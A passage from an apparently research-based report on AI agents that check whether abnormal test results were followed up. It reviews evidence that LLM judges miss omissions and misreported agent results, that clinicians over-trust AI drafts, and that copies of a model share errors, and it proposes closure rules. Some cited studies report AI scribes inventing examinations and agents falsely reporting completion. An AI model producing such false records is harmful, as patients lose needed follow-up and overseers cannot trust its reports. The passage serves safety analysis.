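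The tasks were also short, with at most eight rounds of action, and each faulty run contained only one error. A follow-up agent might work on a case for months and make several related mistakes. Ghafouri assigned each error's severity by rule, without clinician review. The judges were open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably catch more of the misreported values, but Ghafouri did not test any.

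### Errors of omission

LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements, a problem that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) call omission blindness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they studied it in notes of the kind written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

AI scribes also invent things. In a companion study of three commercial products, two recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, though nobody could have examined the patient by phone. An agent that later searched the chart for evidence of an examination would find this false record. But in earlier audits by other researchers, most of the scribes' errors (54% to 86%) were omissions.

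To test the judges, Fox and colleagues checked and corrected consultation notes against the transcripts, then made faulty copies of the notes. In 293 of the copies used for the main results, they removed one fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and in another 202 they added or altered one. The judges saw the transcript and a note, and had to decide whether anything in the note was wrong or missing.

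Fox and colleagues also use the term "paired discrimination", but on a different scale. Their score is the chance that a judge rates the faulty version of a note below the correct one, so guessing gives a score of 0.5 rather than 0. The eight basic judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

These scores depend on comparing each note with a correct version of the same note, which a hospital never has. When shown only one note at a time, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the question, taking several votes and having software optimise the instructions did not help enough to make any of these judges usable.

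This is probably because the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text in the note to compare. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. In one version, the model did this in separate steps, listing the facts without seeing the note and then checking them individually. In the other, a single prompt told the model to list and check the facts, with room to reason before answering.

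| Method | Score on added or altered facts | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best basic judge | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact-by-fact checks | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. It did best with critical omissions, catching 59% of them. When another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact, the single prompt caught only 4 of 57 omissions, and the separate checks caught none. The separate checks were also poor at spotting added or altered facts, so a hospital that used them would need another check for false statements.

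The basic judges had no room to reason before answering, which probably lowered their scores. When Fox and colleagues gave one of them ample room to reason, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered facts also rose, so a gap between the two remained. The team also tested its own judge, which it uses in its commercial evaluation work. That judge scored 0.52 on omissions, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

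Ghafouri's results seem to conflict with these, because a majority of the judges there noticed 95% of the skipped laboratory checks. This is probably because MedAgentBench's tasks state what the agent has to do, so the judges knew what to look for. Fox and colleagues' basic judges were asked only whether anything important was missing.

Suppose an AI agent writes to the nodule patient's family doctor and accurately describes the negative test for a clot, but leaves out the nodule. A judge will probably pass the letter if it simply checks whether the letter is accurate and complete. It is more likely to catch the omissions if it first lists the findings in the radiology report, including the nodule and the three-month scan.

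### Clinicians who review AI drafts

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to approve what an AI system writes. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

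On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The study was small and simulated, and the physicians may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers could be less alert when errors are rarer. Clinicians don't accept everything an AI system offers them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts available. That figure doesn't show whether they caught the errors in the drafts they used.

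A wrong suggestion can even lead experts to reject what they would otherwise have seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

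| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias. A verification agent could create the same conditions by accident, because staff would have good reason to trust its next closure if the first few hundred were all correct.

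Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice that one group received, and that group's scores for diagnostic reasoning were significantly lower. Explanations from the AI system don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The agent's reasoning likewise made Ghafouri's judges worse at spotting misreported values.

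There is less evidence from ordinary care, and it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. In an analysis of the doctors' notes, these consultations could not be reliably distinguished from those without the chatbot, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its conclusions. But the analysis did not test what they would do with a wrong assessment. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of AI scribes have measured the time clinicians save, not whether they catch the errors in the notes they sign.

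### When human review helps

Human review works much better when the reviewer can compare the AI system's output with its source. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who correct a dictated note can usually listen to the recording or remember what they said, but a doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's chart has no recording or memory to check it against.

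This may also explain why studies disagree about how well people notice omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. By contrast, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of AI summaries of patients' charts, concludes that missing information is harder to detect than invented content. Doctors know from experience what a reply to a patient should contain, but they can't know what a summary leaves out of a chart they haven't read. The chart study suggests giving physicians access to the source data so they can check the summary.

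*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A specific warning makes verification easier. Fox and colleagues' separate checks identify the missing fact, so a reviewer only has to check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy, not reread the whole transcript. In ten cases where these checks and the best basic judge disagreed, a physician who did not know which was which sided with the separate checks every time. But ten cases is a small sample, and the physician co-wrote the study.

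A second opinion is also worth more if the person or program giving it has not seen the first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which an AI system and a clinician each diagnosed the same invented cases. When the AI system went first, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases. When it received the clinician's answer first, that rose to 48%, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently. A judge that reads an agent's conclusion before the record could be swayed in the same way.

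Answering before seeing the AI system's analysis did not make clinicians more accurate in that trial. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75%. The AI system was usually right, so following it usually helped. But after clinicians saw its analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, and those cases matter most when a review is meant to catch the AI system's mistakes.

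Running the same agent again does not provide an independent opinion either. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce a published analysis of eye-clinic data. In one part of the test, all six runs in two of the three versions of the software made the same small error in selecting cases, and each left out 184 of 5,978. Anyone who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a wrong answer. If an agent mistakes the nodule patient's first CT for the second, three more runs may well repeat the mistake.

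The most useful human check on such a case may be simply to show a scheduler a dated list of the patient's chest CTs. The scheduler can see in a few seconds that it contains only one scan and no follow-up. A scheduler shown only "follow-up complete" beside an "approve" button will probably press the button.

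## Where would a false confirmation do the most harm?

A false confirmation does the most harm when the disease is serious, the patient feels well and nobody else has a reason to look at the result again. Suspected cancer in a patient without symptoms meets all these conditions. An agent that sometimes makes this mistake can still prevent more missed results than it causes, depending on how often it wrongly closes a case and how many of its other cases staff resolve.

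### A model of benefit and harm

Suppose a hospital has N abnormal results, and a share u of them are open loops. Without an agent, other safeguards, such as a later visit or a phone call from the patient, rescue a share r₀ of the open loops. The number of misses is then

N·u·(1 − r₀)

Now an agent checks every result. It wrongly closes a share f of the open loops (its false-closure rate) and escalates the rest to staff. A share e of the escalated cases get the follow-up they need. Other safeguards rescue a share r₁ of the wrongly closed cases. This share should be smaller than r₀, because a false confirmation stops further checks.

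Patients can miss follow-up because an escalated case never gets done, which happens N·u·(1 − f)·(1 − e) times, or because nobody rescues a wrongly closed one, which happens N·u·f·(1 − r₁) times. Together these come to

N·u·[(1 − e) + f·(e − r₁)]

The agent therefore reduces misses only if

f < (e − r₀) / (e − r₁)

The table uses N = 10,000, u = 8%, r₀ = 50%, r₁ = 10% and f = 5%. All the values are illustrative, though 8% is close to the share of flagged scans without follow-up in the 2009 Houston study.

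| | If staff complete 80% of escalated cases | If staff complete 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses without the agent | 400 | 400 |
| Misses with the agent | 188 | 378 |
| Misses that now carry a "closed" label | 36 | 36 |
| Break-even false-closure rate | 43% | 11% |

In both columns, the agent wrongly closes 40 of the 800 open loops, and other safeguards catch four of those errors. The other 36 are harder to find than the remaining misses, because the remaining misses are still on a list.

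With these numbers, the hospital's capacity to act matters more than the agent's accuracy. If staff complete 55% of escalated cases, eliminating false closures would prevent 18 more misses, while raising completion to 80% would prevent 190. Real outreach may achieve less than either column assumes. In the mFOCUS trial, letters and calls raised completion within 240 days from 34.1% to 42.6%. With those figures as r₀ and e, and the same r₁, the break-even rate is 26%.

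Some of the systems tested for matching scans to recommendations would do little good or even some harm. GPT-4o's estimated false-closure rate with the narrower input was 38%. If staff completed 80% of escalated cases, that rate would leave 373 misses, barely fewer than with no agent, and 274 of them would be labeled "closed". If staff completed 55%, even the trained Llama model's lower rate of 16% would increase misses from 400 to 418. Newer models may do much better, but the outcome depends on e and f, so a hospital needs to know its own values.

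The model also treats e as fixed, although e depends on the workload. At a false-closure rate of 5%, the agent correctly escalates 760 open loops. If it also escalates 5% of the 9,200 closed loops by mistake, staff have 1,220 cases to work through. Making the agent more cautious would lower f but give staff more cases, and if they fell behind, they would complete a smaller share of them.

### A blood test filed as normal

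Once someone has closed a case, little more may be done, as one man's death shows. *Stephen Rhodes*, an English coroner's report (Siddique, 2026), describes a 66-year-old delivery driver who saw his family doctor in September 2024 because he was increasingly short of breath. His result on a blood test for heart failure was 3,473, when a normal result for his age is below 400. The laboratory advised a specialist assessment and a heart ultrasound within two weeks. The practice mistook the result for normal and filed it. Almost six months later, the man collapsed while making a delivery and died.

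He had a narrowed heart valve. About half of patients whose narrowed valve has already caused heart failure die within two years, while the operation to replace the valve carries a risk of 1% to 2%. Siddique thought the man might have survived with earlier treatment.

The result had reached the right practice with the right advice attached. The practice could receive several hundred reports a day, and the doctor could not adequately explain the error. One suggested explanation was that the abnormal value was neither on the front page nor in red. An agent that read the whole report would probably have noticed it, which is a fair argument for using one. But the patient's symptoms did not lead anyone to reopen the result, so hospitals should not assume that only patients without symptoms are at risk.

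### Ranking the situations

The formula gives every miss equal weight, so to compare situations a hospital also has to consider how bad each miss would be. A false closure lowers a patient's chance of follow-up from e to r₁, so its expected harm is (e − r₁) multiplied by the harm of a miss. A rescue also has to come before the damage to be of much use.

The ranking below is a judgement based on documented cases. The categories overlap, and the lower-ranked ones can make any of the others worse.

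| Rank | Situation | Possible harm | Time to harm | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspected cancer without symptoms | Death | Months to years | Probably nobody until symptoms appear |
| 2 | Results pending at discharge | Ranges from minor to death | Days to years | Few people, as the hospital team has moved on |
| 3 | Critical results, such as positive blood cultures | Death | Hours to days | The laboratory, if it phones |
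| 4 | Results filed to the wrong patient or clinician | Depends on the result | Varies | A recipient who questions it |
| 5 | Tests never performed | Depends on the disease | Varies | A patient who expects an appointment |
| 6 | Reports amended after closure | Depends on the change | Varies | Someone who reads the new version |
| 7 | Patients who are hard to reach | Depends on the result | Varies | Staff who see the patient for another reason |

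The nodule patient belongs in the top two rows because the nodule caused no symptoms and the final report came out after the patient went home.

### Suspected cancer without symptoms

Between April 2017 and mid-May 2018, English hospitals reported 41 serious incidents in which a failure to act on imaging delayed a lung cancer diagnosis, according to HSIB. Emergency departments had requested the imaging in 13 of these incidents.

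The family doctor eventually found the report on the woman with the 45 mm shadow through a record system shared with the hospital. A repeat X-ray showed that the shadow had grown slightly and that there was a possible mass in the other lung, a sign that the cancer might have spread. The hospital's inquiry concluded that earlier palliative treatment might have eased her symptoms better or modestly extended her life.

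MICA's *Test Tracking Processes*, advice from a malpractice insurer, includes a case even closer to the nodule example. A 64-year-old had a chest CT for shortness of breath. The radiologist found a nodule and recommended close monitoring, but the primary care doctor never told the patient, who died of lung cancer 18 months later.

Few nodule patients would be harmed this way, because only about 5% of nodules are malignant. But for the same reason, a hospital would get very little warning of a faulty agent. It would expect about one cancer for every 20 nodule cases the agent wrongly closed, and it might not learn of that cancer for a year or more, during which the agent could keep making the same mistake.

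### Results pending at discharge

Information can be lost at discharge even when the hospital team already has it. VA OIG's *Delayed Cancer Diagnosis and Deficiencies in Care Coordination for a Patient* (2023) describes a patient in Shreveport, Louisiana, whose scan for blocked arteries also showed a liver lesion. The radiologist recommended further tests. A trainee doctor copied the report into the daily notes on the third and fourth days of the stay but did not comment on follow-up. The patient went home on the fifth day with a discharge summary that did not mention the lesion.

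An agent searching this chart would have found the lesion in two progress notes and might have concluded that the team was dealing with it. A false confirmation is more dangerous when the result is still pending, because the team has nothing to copy into its notes. The family doctor may not know that the test exists, so if an agent wrongly closes the case, there may be nobody left who would think to ask about it. The harm can also come quickly, as it did for the child whose urine culture nobody followed up. Pending results therefore rank above critical results, for which the laboratory's phone call is an additional safeguard.

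### Positive blood cultures and other critical results

With an infection, a false confirmation may leave only days to correct the mistake. The coroner's report *Judith Marsland*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes a woman who went to an English emergency department with bleeding and abdominal pain. Her blood tests showed raised markers of inflammation and too much acid in the blood. The gynaecology team did not review or act on the results and discharged her without antibiotics. She returned in septic shock and died two days later, in November 2025.

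Blood cultures are a particular problem because bacteria usually take one to two days to grow, by which time the patient may be at home. *Bacteremia Identified After Emergency Department Discharge in Adults* (Wolfovitz Barchad, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) covers 181 patients at a Jerusalem hospital whose bacteremia was identified after they had been sent home. None came back before the hospital contacted them. After the results arrived, 67 (37%) returned and were admitted. Doctors started or changed antibiotics for 101 of the 170 patients whose records covered this.

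Only two of the 181 patients (1.1%), both in their nineties, died within 30 days, but the hospital had followed up these patients' results. If an agent had wrongly closed their cases, many would have gone without a change of treatment, and the study can't show how many of them would have died.

Many positive cultures do not need treatment because skin bacteria have contaminated the sample. In Jerusalem, staff judged 1,504 of 4,635 positive sets (32%) to be contaminated. Closing such a case is correct if a clinician has made that judgement and recorded it. *Impact of an Algorithm to Triage Patients Discharged From the Emergency Department* tested rules to help with the decision. After a hospital system introduced the rules, no patient whose culture staff attributed to contamination had an infection-related safety event. But that part of the study included only 65 patients, so a rate of about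 4% could have gone unnoticed.

A positive culture can also fail to reach the person making the next decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Honoria Culshaw (2): Prevention of future deaths report* describes a swab from a pacemaker wound that tested positive five days before surgeons repositioned the pacemaker. The coroner could not establish who on the surgical team knew about the result. A record that the laboratory had issued the result would not have shown who knew about it.

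Critical results leave the least time for a rescue, so a hospital with unreliable phone reporting should rank them first.

### Results filed to the wrong patient or clinician

An attempt to correct one error can send a result to the wrong person. VA OIG's *Multiple Failures in Test Results Follow-up for a Patient* describes a patient in Hampton, Virginia, whose CT scan in July 2019 showed possible prostate cancer. The surgeon who received the result did not act on it. In late 2020, a primary care clinician did not follow up an abnormal blood test for prostate disease.

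In March 2021 the same clinician entered an order for a bone scan incorrectly. A technologist tried to fix it, but the corrected order named a nurse who knew nothing about the patient as the person who had placed it. The scan showed that the cancer might have spread to the bones, but the system did not send the result to any clinician who could act on it. A new primary care clinician came across it the following month. An agent checking this order would have found a completed scan, a signed report and a named recipient.

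The named clinician may also have left. VA OIG (2019) describes a patient whose primary care clinician ordered two scans and left before they took place. A colleague reviewed the results and ordered another test, which suggested cancer in 2016. The patient did not have a full evaluation until the spring of 2018, and a biopsy confirmed cancer that summer.

These cases involve the wrong clinician. Filing a result under the wrong patient could be worse because it could harm two people. If the nodule patient's first report went into another person's chart, the nodule patient's own chart would show no unfinished follow-up for an agent to find. If the other person was also waiting for a chest CT, an agent might accept the misfiled report as proof that their scan had been done.

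### Tests never performed

Cancelling an overdue order shortens the backlog without providing the test. VA OIG's *Delays and Deficiencies in Management of Selected Radiology and Nuclear Medicine* (2019) estimated that staff had broken VA policy in about 106,000 of 442,000 cancellations. Staff had wrongly cancelled 49% of 177,000 "obsolete" requests, which were more than 60 days past their intended date, mostly without a documented clinical review.

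The policy required staff to alert the clinician who had ordered the scan, and a qualified clinician to confirm that the patient no longer needed it. Managers assumed that the alert met both requirements, so for thousands of patients they treated a delivered message as proof that a clinician had made that decision.

The estimates for cancellations come from a sample of only 113 requests, and many cancellations probably did no harm. About 40,300 of the obsolete requests were duplicates. The auditors found that patients had completed about 268,000 of 299,000 recommendations for immediate follow-up care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Thousands of VA medical tests improperly canceled or delayed, audit finds* reports that the auditors did not find that any veterans had been harmed, but they could easily have missed a rare but serious case in so small a sample.

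Giuffrida and Ginannini's *Safe Practices for Diagnostic Results* describes a patient who did not have a routine mammogram her doctor had ordered but kept coming to her regular appointments. Five years later, another mammogram led to a diagnosis of breast cancer. Her chart still contained the old note, "Mammo pending; no result." That note was accurate, and anyone who read it could have acted on it, but an agent that closed the case would have removed even that clue.

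### Reports amended after closure

A follow-up that was correctly closed after a preliminary report can need reopening when the final report arrives. Giuffrida and Ginannini describe a patient who had an ultrasound for testicular pain. The initial verbal report was that the testicle was not twisted. The final written report a week later noted a "suspicious mass" and recommended a visit to a urologist. A nurse practitioner and a physician both signed it, but nobody told the patient, who returned in pain seven months later with a large mass.

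An agent would have had good grounds to close the case after the verbal report. If it never looked again, it would have missed the mass, and if it accepted the two signatures as proof of follow-up, it would have closed the case a second time. In the malpractice claims that Giuffrida and Ginannini discuss, the most common reason for a delay was that a clinician acknowledged information but did not follow up (39%). The next most common was failure to report or communicate (30%).

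### Patients who are hard to reach

When a patient doesn't answer the phone, a limit on attempts may lead to a false closure. An agent might call three times, record the outreach as complete and close the case, although the patient still doesn't know the result. MICA advises that the number of attempts should depend on the result. A dangerous laboratory value may require several calls, or a call to another doctor who is in touch with the patient. For a pathology result that could mean a fatal disease, MICA recommends continuing to try to reach the patient by every method possible.

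Patients may also understand the message but be unable to act on it because of cost, insurance, transport or childcare. Closing the case would hide their need for a different kind of help.

False closures look less harmful for this group in the model because staff would complete fewer of the escalated cases anyway, which is partly why the group ranks last. But the calculation treats poor outreach as fixed, and a hospital that relied on it would have little reason to improve its outreach.

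Once staff stop trying to contact a patient, whether anyone discovers a missed result may depend on chance. MICA describes a biller at a gynaecology practice who was preparing a patient's account for debt collection. While reading the chart, the biller found abnormal results from an examination of the cervix that nobody had given to the patient.

### Why an average error rate can hide the danger

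The agent's error rate can look high or low depending on the denominator. In the worked example, the agent wrongly closes 40 open loops, or 5% of them. But most of the 10,000 results need no action, so if the agent makes no other errors, it handles 99.6% of all results correctly, and about 99.6% of its closures are correct. A hospital that saw only the last two percentages might reasonably think the agent was safe.

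Even the false-closure rate can mislead if the mistakes fall mainly on one group. Suppose 100 of the 800 open loops concern possible cancer. The agent wrongly closes 26% of those and 2% of the rest, and staff complete 55% of escalated cases.

| Open loops | Number | False-closure rate | Misses without the agent | Misses with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible cancer | 100 | 26% | 50 | 57 |
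| All others | 700 | 2% | 350 | 321 |
| Total | 800 | 5% | 400 | 378 |

The agent reduces the total number of misses but increases the number among patients who may have cancer. Such a pattern is plausible because seriously ill patients tend to have many scans, which leads to more wrong matches.

An agent's average accuracy could hide its errors on one group of patients in the Jerusalem study. Nine of the 181 patients had infections of the heart valves or of lines in their blood vessels, and all nine had to go into hospital. They were younger than the other patients, with a median age of 57, and eight had a device such as a catheter or an artificial valve. An agent that wrongly closed all nine of these cases but handled the other 172 correctly would be 95% accurate.

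### How one fault could close many loops

A software fault can affect every patient whose record has the same feature, whereas people make mistakes one at a time. Suppose the hospital handles 10,000 abnormal results a month and staff complete 80% of escalated cases. One agent wrongly closes 40 open loops every month. Another makes no false closures for 19 months, then a software update causes it to close all 800 open loops in the twentieth. On average, 5% of open loops are falsely closed and 188 results are missed each month with either agent. But in the second agent's bad month, 720 results are missed, compared with 400 without an agent. Testing that agent in any earlier month would have shown no false closures.

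Staff would probably notice if escalations stopped completely. A fault that affected only one laboratory or one type of scan could last much longer.

Ordinary health software has already failed on this scale, as with the unknown queue in Spokane. Several more examples emerged in 2026:

| Place | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | Communication failures in the Encompass record system affected referrals | 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer |
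| Jersey | Software linking the hospital to family doctors failed to deliver discharge letters | About 7,300 letters |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | A technical fault prevented family doctors from seeing laboratory results | Thousands of results |

The figures come from *Encompass failures affected 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer* (Love Ballymena, 2026), *Hospital discharge letter crisis a "risk to patient safety"* (Sharp, 2026) and *Technical glitch prevented doctors from seeing thousands of lab results* (Connors, 2026). They are counts of affected records, not injured patients. An earlier software error in Newfoundland and Labrador may have delayed results for 615 patients. A health official quoted in the provincial government's *Health and Community Services Advises of Software Error* had seen no evidence of harm at that point.

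A shared fault can come from a deliberate design choice. England's electronic referral service removes a referral from a hospital's worklist when staff accept it or book an appointment. It also removes any referral that has had no action for 180 days, so that long lists don't slow the system down. Dresti (2026), in *Electronic referrals for ongoing care*, a report for HSSIB, found that some referrals had disappeared this way before anyone booked an appointment, without the hospital's knowledge. An agent that took a patient's absence from the worklist as proof that the referral had been dealt with would also close these neglected cases.

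Small errors in stored data can have the same effect. In Newfoundland and Labrador, wrong or missing fax numbers delayed results for doctors who received them only by fax, according to NL Health Services' *Update on Laboratory Results Transmission Issue* (2026). The results were still available in other systems, so an agent that looked there would have found nothing missing. NL Health Services' *Update on CorCare Clinical Results Delivery* (2026) adds that other faults in the province's new record system, CorCare, may have delayed results or sent them to the wrong place. Lockyer (2026), the health service's chief information officer, asked doctors to get in touch if they were notified of a delivery to CorCare but could not access that system.

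In November 2025, a change meant to respect doctors' preferred addresses took effect in Alberta. Alberta Health Services' *Results Delivery for Future Orders* (March 2026) explains that the change sent some results to unexpected locations because doctors had updated their main address after placing the order.

Adding more AI agents to check the first one may not help much if they all make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model were wrong on the same forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.68, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The number of independent forecasters that n copies are worth is

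n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

For ten copies, this gives about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how much the models share a flaw. If all three had sensibly answered "50%" to every question, their errors would have matched perfectly because they faced the same uncertain events. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, for example because some questions are hard for all models.

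Forecasting is also a different task from checking a chart, so these correlations can't predict an agent's false-closure rate. But some medical records would mislead almost any model. If a hospital's system labelled every cancelled chest CT as "completed", agents from three companies could all read the nodule patient's record correctly and still wrongly conclude that the second scan had taken place.

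## What would a verification agent need before it could be trusted to route results?

A hospital could reasonably let an AI agent flag results, send reminders and route cases fairly early, as long as it can't take a patient off the list. The agent should be allowed to close cases only much later. It would first need a strict definition of a closed loop and direct access to the records that prove closure. It would also have to pass a test on at least 300 open loops without wrongly closing any. Park and colleagues' test of scan matching contained only about 150 open loops, and even the most cautious system would have wrongly closed roughly 16% of them.

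Routing depends on verification because an agent may send the nodule report to the wrong doctor. A later check that finds no second CT can still lead to a correction, but only if the check is reliable.

### What closes a case

Each kind of result needs its own definition of closure, based on evidence that follow-up was completed. Records of earlier steps are poor substitutes, as the lost orders in Spokane and the unused colonoscopy bookings at the Brigham showed. A hospital's own clinicians would have to adjust the definitions suggested below.

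| Result | Evidence that closes the case | Records that leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule that needs a repeat CT | A completed chest CT within the recommended period, with a final report that compares the nodule | An order, a booking or a chest X-ray |
| Blood in the stool | A colonoscopy report | A referral or a booking |
| Suspicious mammogram | A biopsy result, or a further imaging report that finds no need for one | A letter to the patient |
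| Positive blood culture after discharge | A record that the patient received a suitable antibiotic, or a clinician's note that the sample was contaminated | A phone call or an unfilled prescription |
| Dangerous potassium level | A repeat test within the safe range | A completed read-back |
| Any result that a clinician decides not to pursue | A signed note from the responsible clinician, with the reason | A click on "reviewed" |

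A follow-up test can itself need follow-up. If the second CT shows that the nodule has grown, the patient has had the recommended scan, but the new report opens a second case.

Definitions this strict will leave some completed follow-ups on the list. A patient may have had the scan at a hospital whose records the agent can't read. In the mFOCUS trial, nearly a third of the patients should not have been on the overdue list. Staff would phone some of these people unnecessarily. The remedy is to obtain the outside report. Accepting a note that someone has requested it would repeat the mistake in the Kansas case.

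Some recommendations are too vague to check. If a report suggests follow-up without naming a scan or a date, the agent should ask the radiologist for the missing details and keep the case open in the meantime. Radiologists could receive many such questions, but a reporting template that requires the scan type and date would prevent most of them.

### Open by default

A case should stay open until the agent finds the required evidence, even if a search fails or a deadline expires. England's electronic referral service, by contrast, removes referrals from the worklist after 180 days without action.

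The list could grow until nobody can work through it, like the alert backlog in central Alabama. An agent can reduce this risk by separating overdue cases from those that are merely unfinished. Once the nodule patient has an order and a booking, staff have nothing to do until the scan is due. Clinicians also need a legitimate way to close cases when the patient has declined the scan, moved away or died. Parkland records such reasons separately from completed scans. Clinicians could select a reason just to shorten the list, so auditors should check those closures too.

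### How the agent should check

The checking program should search the source records itself and ignore the routing agent's account. Ghafouri's judges did no better than guessing when they saw only an agent's answer. If the routing agent received only the first page of a patient's scans, a checker that relied on that page would also miss the rest.

Source records can also be wrong, as when a system labels a cancelled CT "completed". The agent would catch many of these errors if it required two records that are unlikely to both be wrong, such as a completed status and a final report describing the images.

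Fixed rules should decide everything they can, such as whether the patient's identity matches, whether the scan covered the chest and whether it took place in the right period. In Ghafouri's test, rules were better than LLM judges at catching false completions. Some rule-based software already exists, including the "trigger tools" that Faber describes, which flag records whose pattern of events suggests a missed follow-up. A language model is still useful for questions that depend on meaning, such as whether the second report discusses the same nodule.

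The agent should close a case only if both the rules and the language model accept the evidence. Suppose the rules wrongly pass 20% of open loops and the model wrongly passes 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of open loops will get past both. If the rules also pass every open loop that the model wrongly passes, 10% will get past both, the same as with the model alone.

This safeguard creates work. If the rules and the model each recognise 90% of completed follow-ups, they might both recognise only 81%. In a hospital with 9,200 completed follow-ups a month, staff would have to sort out about 1,750 cases that needed no action. Most would take only a few minutes, but a busy department would understandably want to loosen the rules.

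### One named owner

Each open case needs one named person responsible for the next step. In the Kansas case, sending the result to both clinicians again would not have helped, because both already knew about it and neither realised that the order was missing.

When a case is handed over, the original owner should keep it until the new owner accepts it. For the nodule patient, the emergency doctor would remain responsible until the family doctor agreed to take over. That agreement is only an acknowledgement, so it should change who owns the case without closing it.

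Names go out of date, as they did when the VA's trainees changed posts, so the agent should check rotas and leave records. If the owner is unavailable, it should pass the case to whoever is on duty in a specified role. Clinicians may also reasonably fear being blamed for software they can't inspect, so the hospital should log what the agent showed each owner and when.

### When a closed case reopens

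A case should reopen if someone amends the report, cancels the scan or moves it to another patient's chart. For the patient with testicular pain, this rule would have reopened the case when the final report arrived.

Many amendments only correct a spelling or a billing detail, and reopening a case for each one would waste time. The agent could compare the original and amended reports and reopen the case only if the findings or the recommendation had changed. It also wouldn't need to reopen a case when a duplicate order is cancelled, as long as an identical order is still active. Because an amendment may not reach every copy of a report, the agent should also recheck the radiology system at set intervals.

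### The rules applied to the nodule patient

The agent would work through the following records, starting on the day the radiologist signs the final report.

| Record | What the agent looks for | What it does if this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version of the first CT report | The nodule, the recommended scan and the due date | Asks the radiologist for the missing detail |
| Identity details in both systems | The same name, date of birth and record number | Stops and asks staff to resolve the mismatch |
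| Record of ownership | A named doctor who has accepted the case | Keeps the emergency doctor as owner and alerts the consultant on duty |
| Radiology department's order list | An active order for a second chest CT | Reminds the owner within a week |
| Radiology schedule | An appointment about three months after the first CT | Asks a scheduler to call the patient |
| Radiology image archive | Chest CT images from the right period | Tells the owner and has staff contact the patient soon after the due date |
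| Second CT report | A final report that compares the nodule with the first scan | Asks the radiologist for a comparison |
| Clinician's notes | If there is no scan, a signed decision not to do one, with the reason | Keeps the case open |

The agent checks early for the order in the radiology department's own system, in case the department never received the one shown in the chart.

The date rule would reject a scan done too early, such as a chest CT for pneumonia a week after the first scan, even if a language model classified it as the follow-up. The case would stay open, but the agent should show the new report to the owner, who might change the plan.

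If the radiology system doesn't respond, the agent should record that the search failed and try again. It shouldn't report that the patient has had no scan, and it certainly shouldn't assume that the scan took place.

### Four stages of testing

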